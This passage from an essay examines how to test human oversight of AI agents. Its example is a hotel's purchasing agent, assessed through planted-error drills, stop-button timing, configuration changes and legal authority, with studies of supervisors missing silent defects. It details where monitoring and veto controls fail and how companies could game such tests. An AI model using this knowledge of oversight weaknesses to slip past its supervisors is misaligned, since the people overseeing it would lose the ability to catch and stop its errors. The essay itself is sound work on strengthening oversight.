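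The new wording meets four criteria. It names an observable power, cancelling an order. It specifies when the power must exist and over which actions, so the company can't answer a complaint about a deleted file with evidence about orders. It sets a threshold. A night manager can also hold the title and still fail the test, for instance because the shop's website rejects their password.

Many legal rules meet only some of these criteria. The FAA's rule for small drones refers to the ability to take direct control "immediately" but sets no time limit. The watch alarm on a ship's bridge has a set interval of 3 to 12 minutes, but it tests only whether someone can press a button.

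An examiner can check a nominal definition too, but a name missing from the register shows only that somebody else holds the title.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a similar choice for inspectors under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. An inspector could use a checklist with items such as whether there is a stop button. Researchers could instead have overseers monitor the system for a set period, and record whether the overseers detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right decisions. Checklists take little work, but a company can pass one even if its overseers detect no bad outputs.

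Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with testing, for example by running tests where the checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong, because a stop button that does nothing gets the same tick as one that works. It would be safer to decide what to test by how much harm a failure could do.

### Controllability and observability

Control engineers have exact terms for the two abilities that these tests measure. Rudolf Kalman developed both around 1960. Engineers describe a system by its state (everything about it now that affects what it does next), its inputs (what somebody can do to it) and its outputs (what somebody can see of it). A system is *controllable* if inputs can take it from any state to any other state. It is *observable* if a person who knows the inputs and watches the outputs for a while can work out the state.

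The hotel's agent was not observable to the assistant manager if the screen looked the same with one account as with four, because no amount of attention can distinguish two states that produce the same display. By contrast, everyone could see where the runaway drone near Gatwick was going, but the kill switch had no effect.

Full controllability of an agent is unnecessary, and it is also impossible because some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. A sensible narrower standard is that, from any state the agent is likely to reach, the person can bring it to an acceptable one in time. A veto is the simplest case because the person only has to stop the agent.

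An engineer can settle both questions by calculation for systems with simple, known equations. Manheim and Homewood point out that controllability depends on a known system and sufficient feedback, and that it becomes impossible to design controls to limit failures if the context changes or the system's actions are unconstrained. Nobody has equations for an agent built on a language model, so an examiner has to answer both questions by experiment, and the result will be a success rate rather than a yes or no.

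The engineering terms also leave out the person. On the Royal Majesty, a second radio positioning system made the ship's true position observable, but the officers didn't consult it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing conditions. To monitor a system, people must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the intervention must be feasible at that moment. A person can fail at any of these points, so an examiner has to test the person and the software together.

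### Five tests on one purchasing agent

Suppose the hotel company has grown into a chain, and its purchasing agent now takes 600 actions an hour, such as comparing prices, placing orders and writing to suppliers. The assistant manager supervises the agent and has a stop button. The administrator sets its permissions. The finance director has authority over all purchasing, and the company's register lists the night manager as the agent's "controller". An examiner tests each definition of control in turn.

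To test for control by physical input, the examiner compares the agent's actions with the log of human input. The examiner first types and clicks at noted times to check that the log records these inputs and labels them as human. For the hour under study, the log contains one human command, a list of supplies that the assistant manager pasted in at nine o'clock. The threshold is how much a command must specify. If it must specify the item, the quantity and the supplier, the list doesn't qualify, and nobody physically controlled any of the 600 actions.

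The assistant manager needs 12 seconds to review an action, so they can review at most 300 an hour, and half the actions go unreviewed. They therefore have to choose which actions to review. Reviewing every action in order would be worse, because after an hour they would be reading about actions from half an hour earlier, and the agent would have taken 300 more since then.

The examiner then plants 20 improper orders among the actions that the assistant manager reviews. The assistant manager catches 18, or 90%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 68% to 99%. If the true catch rate were only 68%, the assistant manager would still catch 18 or more about one time in forty. If the company's threshold were 80%, this result would not show that the assistant manager had met it. With 20 improper orders, only a perfect score would show that. Catching 90 out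 of 100 would also be enough, because the interval would run from 82% to 95%.

The 90% applies only to actions that somebody reviewed. If errors are equally common in the other half, the share of all errors caught is

*0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45*

or 45%, with an interval from about 34% to 49%. A company that advertised a 90% catch rate would be accurate about its employee and misleading about its agent. The assistant manager could raise the overall figure by choosing the riskier actions to review, and the examiner could measure this by planting errors anywhere in the agent's work.

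The examiner must also count false alarms, because a supervisor who rejects everything catches all 20 errors. If the assistant manager wrongly blocks 6 of the 280 ordinary actions they review, the false alarm rate is about 2%, which most companies could tolerate. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends a similar range of measurements, covering detection, intervention quality, time, mental workload and recovery, "not merely the presence of an approval widget".

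To test the veto, the examiner runs 30 unannounced stop drills, some halfway through an order, and times each from the press of the button to the agent's last action. The stop takes effect after 40 seconds, and the agent acts every six seconds, so it completes six or seven more actions. The assistant manager also needs at least 12 seconds to recognise a mistake, which brings the total to at least eight or nine.

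What an agent leaves behind when it is interrupted also matters. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and noted that an interrupted agent might abort at once or finish its current step, and that designers must decide how to reverse recent actions. They recommend that independent evaluators verify that such controls exist and behave as expected. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns the Act's oversight duties into checks, including one that confirms an operator can take control "at any time during operation". No number of drills can fully confirm this. For example, thirty successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

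To test control through configuration, the examiner changes a setting and measures how the agent's behaviour changes. For example, the agent receives the same 100 shopping tasks before and after the administrator lowers the bank's limit on a single payment from £500 to £200. Payments above £200 fall from 30 to none. The administrator then adds an instruction to prefer suppliers that give refunds, and the share of refundable orders rises from 60% to 85%. Because an agent's choices vary from run to run, the examiner can be fairly confident only that the true rise is between 13 and 37 percentage points. Both settings give the administrator some control, but the payment limit gives much more.

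The examiner also asks each of the four employees to change the limit, and only the administrator succeeds. The company would have to retest the instruction whenever the developer updates the model.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) doubts that tests before deployment are enough, because nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. It concludes that people must assess an agent's actions while it runs. The argument is sound for instructions, which might fail in a sequence nobody tested, but weaker for enforced limits, because the bank applies the £200 limit to a payment whatever the agent did beforehand.

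The examiner tests legal authority by reading documents. The register, contracts and board minutes can prove who appointed whom, when, and which orders each person had the right to give. A signature can prove that the night manager accepted the post. None of these documents can prove that an order would reach the agent, that anyone would carry it out in time, or that the night manager knew what the agent was doing. Documents can even conceal a gap in responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template for describing oversight to a hiring system, they found two designated overseers and a risk that neither would take responsibility.

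The examiner can learn a little more by asking the finance director to forbid all purchases from one supplier and timing how long the agent takes to comply. If the order passes through two managers and takes effect the next morning, the finance director has authority over next week's purchases but hardly any over today's. However, the examiner is then testing a chain of command that ends with someone else configuring the agent.

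| Definition | What the examiner finds | Who counts as controlling the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Physical input | One human command in the hour, which specifies no single action | Nobody |
| Supervision | Half the actions reviewed, and 18 of 20 planted errors caught among them | The assistant manager, for the actions they review |
| Veto | A stop takes effect after 40 seconds and six or seven more actions | The assistant manager, over a long run of actions but not over any one of them |
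| Configuration | A lower payment limit ends all larger payments, and an instruction changes some choices | The administrator, over what the settings cover |
| Legal authority | The finance director may give orders, and the register names the night manager | The finance director by right, and the night manager by designation |

The answers in the table are about the agent's work in general, and they are clearer in a dispute about one act. Suppose one of the unreviewed actions was a non-refundable deposit of £150 for furniture that nobody wanted. Nobody typed or reviewed the order, and the assistant manager couldn't have stopped a payment they didn't know about, but the administrator could have required approval for every non-refundable payment. Of the tests that measure a power over the agent, only configuration identifies somebody who could have prevented the deposit.

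### Who already measures oversight

Airports have the most developed system of this kind. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many airports judge their security screeners by the share of planted threat images they detect. Under EU rules, a screener at one of these airports who falls below the minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to the X-ray machine. The airport they studied had an average detection rate of 88%. In Britain, the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists the fictional threats approved for use on screening equipment, so airports don't create their own test images.

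The guidance for AI agents is looser. In May 2026, Singapore's media and digital technology regulator, IMDA, published version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework tells organisations to audit their human overseers regularly, and suggests tracking how often they reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that overseers approve everything, and very short response times may mean that they are tired or trust the agent too much. The framework also suggests looking for overseers whose decisions differ greatly from everyone else's.

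These figures are easy to collect because they come from ordinary logs, but they are weaker evidence than planted errors. A low rejection rate, like a high approval rate for an agent's prompts, may only mean that the agent rarely errs. Short response times are more informative than long ones. Someone who takes two seconds to approve something that needs 12 seconds to review hasn't read it, but a one-minute response may include time spent on something else.

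Other advice from IMDA would make control easier to test. It prefers limits enforced by the surrounding system over instructions in a prompt, especially for riskier actions. It also recommends that agents refuse to act by default when their human supervisors are unreachable. An examiner could test this by disconnecting the assistant manager's screen and checking whether the agent waits.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) describes the closest match to a planted-error test for people supervising agents. In the experiment, 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect that the automatic checks missed. In two others, the checks failed and a comment explained why. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

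Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company that asked its supervisors how confident they were would therefore learn very little about whether they were catching mistakes. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference to the share of defects fixed, but skill in the programming language did. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

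The study also tried to detect good oversight from behaviour. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish successful reviews from failed ones, and eye movements were not reliable enough to use on their own. People who fixed the defect spent longer on the task than those who did not (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8) and went without typing for more of that time (62% compared with 43%), presumably because they were reading and thinking. This is a problem for using activity logs to prove supervision, because people who supervise well may record less activity.

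Another approach is to set the reliability a company wants and measure how much human work is needed to reach it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation called READY that compared two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. If those shares applied to the purchasing agent's 600 actions, the assistant manager would spend about 47 minutes of every hour reviewing with one system and 36 with the other. Two agents with similar accuracy could therefore differ in whether one person can supervise them.

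Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That is the right aim, but serious errors may be so rare that a company would have to wait years to observe enough of them. The company can test oversight in an afternoon by planting errors, though this measures something slightly different.

### Objections to testing

People can game tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 planted threat images, and they judged 34% unrealistic in some way. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, and others lay where no terrorist would hide them. A screener who learns to recognise these signs can score well by looking for badly faked images instead of bombs.

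The same study suggests that more convincing fake images are possible, because the problems were mostly in one kind of image. Screeners found problems in 65% of the images that placed a threat among loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those that placed it in a bag. Convincing fakes should be even easier to make for a purchasing agent, since an examiner can copy an improper order from a real incident and the screen will display it like any other.

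Companies have more room to cheat than their employees do, because they can choose which errors to plant. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in one task and 8% in another. A company that planted only the easier errors could report a high score. An outsider should therefore choose the errors, much as British airports draw on an approved library, and keep them secret until the test is over.

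A related objection is that people behave differently during a test. Rare targets are harder to find than common ones. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people detected a smaller share of targets when they appeared in about 2% of images than in 50%. The examiner at the hotel planted 20 errors among 300 actions, or one in 15. If the agent errs once in 500 actions, the assistant manager's score of 18 probably overstates the share of errors they would catch in ordinary work.

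The examiner could plant errors at the natural rate, but 20 errors would then take 10,000 reviews, or about 33 hours of continuous work. It is better to leave the test running permanently, as airports do. The assistant manager then works all year with one planted error in every few dozen actions, and so is tested under normal working conditions. Permanent testing also narrows the gap between laboratory tasks and real supervision that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* criticises.

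Permanent testing may also improve the performance it measures. In the programming experiment, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Some of that may have been practice, since there was no comparison group without feedback. The effect of a single visible failure seems to fade quickly. Participants fixed half of the silent defects that came straight after one, but only one of eleven when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they support planting errors frequently rather than running an annual exercise.

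Testing also costs money, and Langer and colleagues worry about small businesses in particular. For the purchasing agent, the 30 stop drills take only 20 minutes of waiting, and the assistant manager can review the 20 planted orders in four minutes. But writing realistic errors and interpreting the results take expertise that a small hotel doesn't have, and the company may need to repeat the work after an update or a change of staff. A trade association or the agent's developer could supply ready-made tests, preferably with an outsider choosing which ones to use.

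Thresholds are harder to defend as facts, because somebody has to choose them. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from an aviation security research centre, quotes the EU rule that cabin baggage screeners should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time and must then stop for at least ten. No experiment could show that 20 minutes is right and 21 is wrong. If the hotel adopted the same limit, the assistant manager would review for 40 minutes an hour and see 200 of the agent's actions instead of 300. One of the two systems in the READY comparison would then need more reviewing than one person was allowed to do.

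Choosing a threshold is a policy decision, but testing makes it visible. The examiner can report as a fact that the assistant manager catches about 45% of all errors. If the agent makes one error in 500 actions, the manager then misses about two errors every three hours. A hotel may accept that for towels, but a hospital could not accept it for medicines. If the rule requires only "effective" oversight, somebody still chooses a threshold but doesn't state it. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant.

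The objection from victims is more serious. A shop that has lost money can read a register, but it can't run stop drills inside the hotel company or plant errors in the work of the company's agent. A definition that lets the shop identify somebody is more useful to it than one that requires an expert and access to the company's logs.

Making liability depend on tested control could also reward companies for having weak controls. If the hotel had to pay only when it controlled its agent, it would benefit from having a slow stop button and a supervisor who catches nothing, because it could use both to show that it lacked control. The SEC avoided this problem with Knight Capital by treating the lack of adequate controls as the violation. A court can do much the same by holding the hotel company to its orders regardless of who controlled the agent, and using the test results to decide whether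 anyone was careless. The company should have to produce those results, since only it could have run the tests before the accident.
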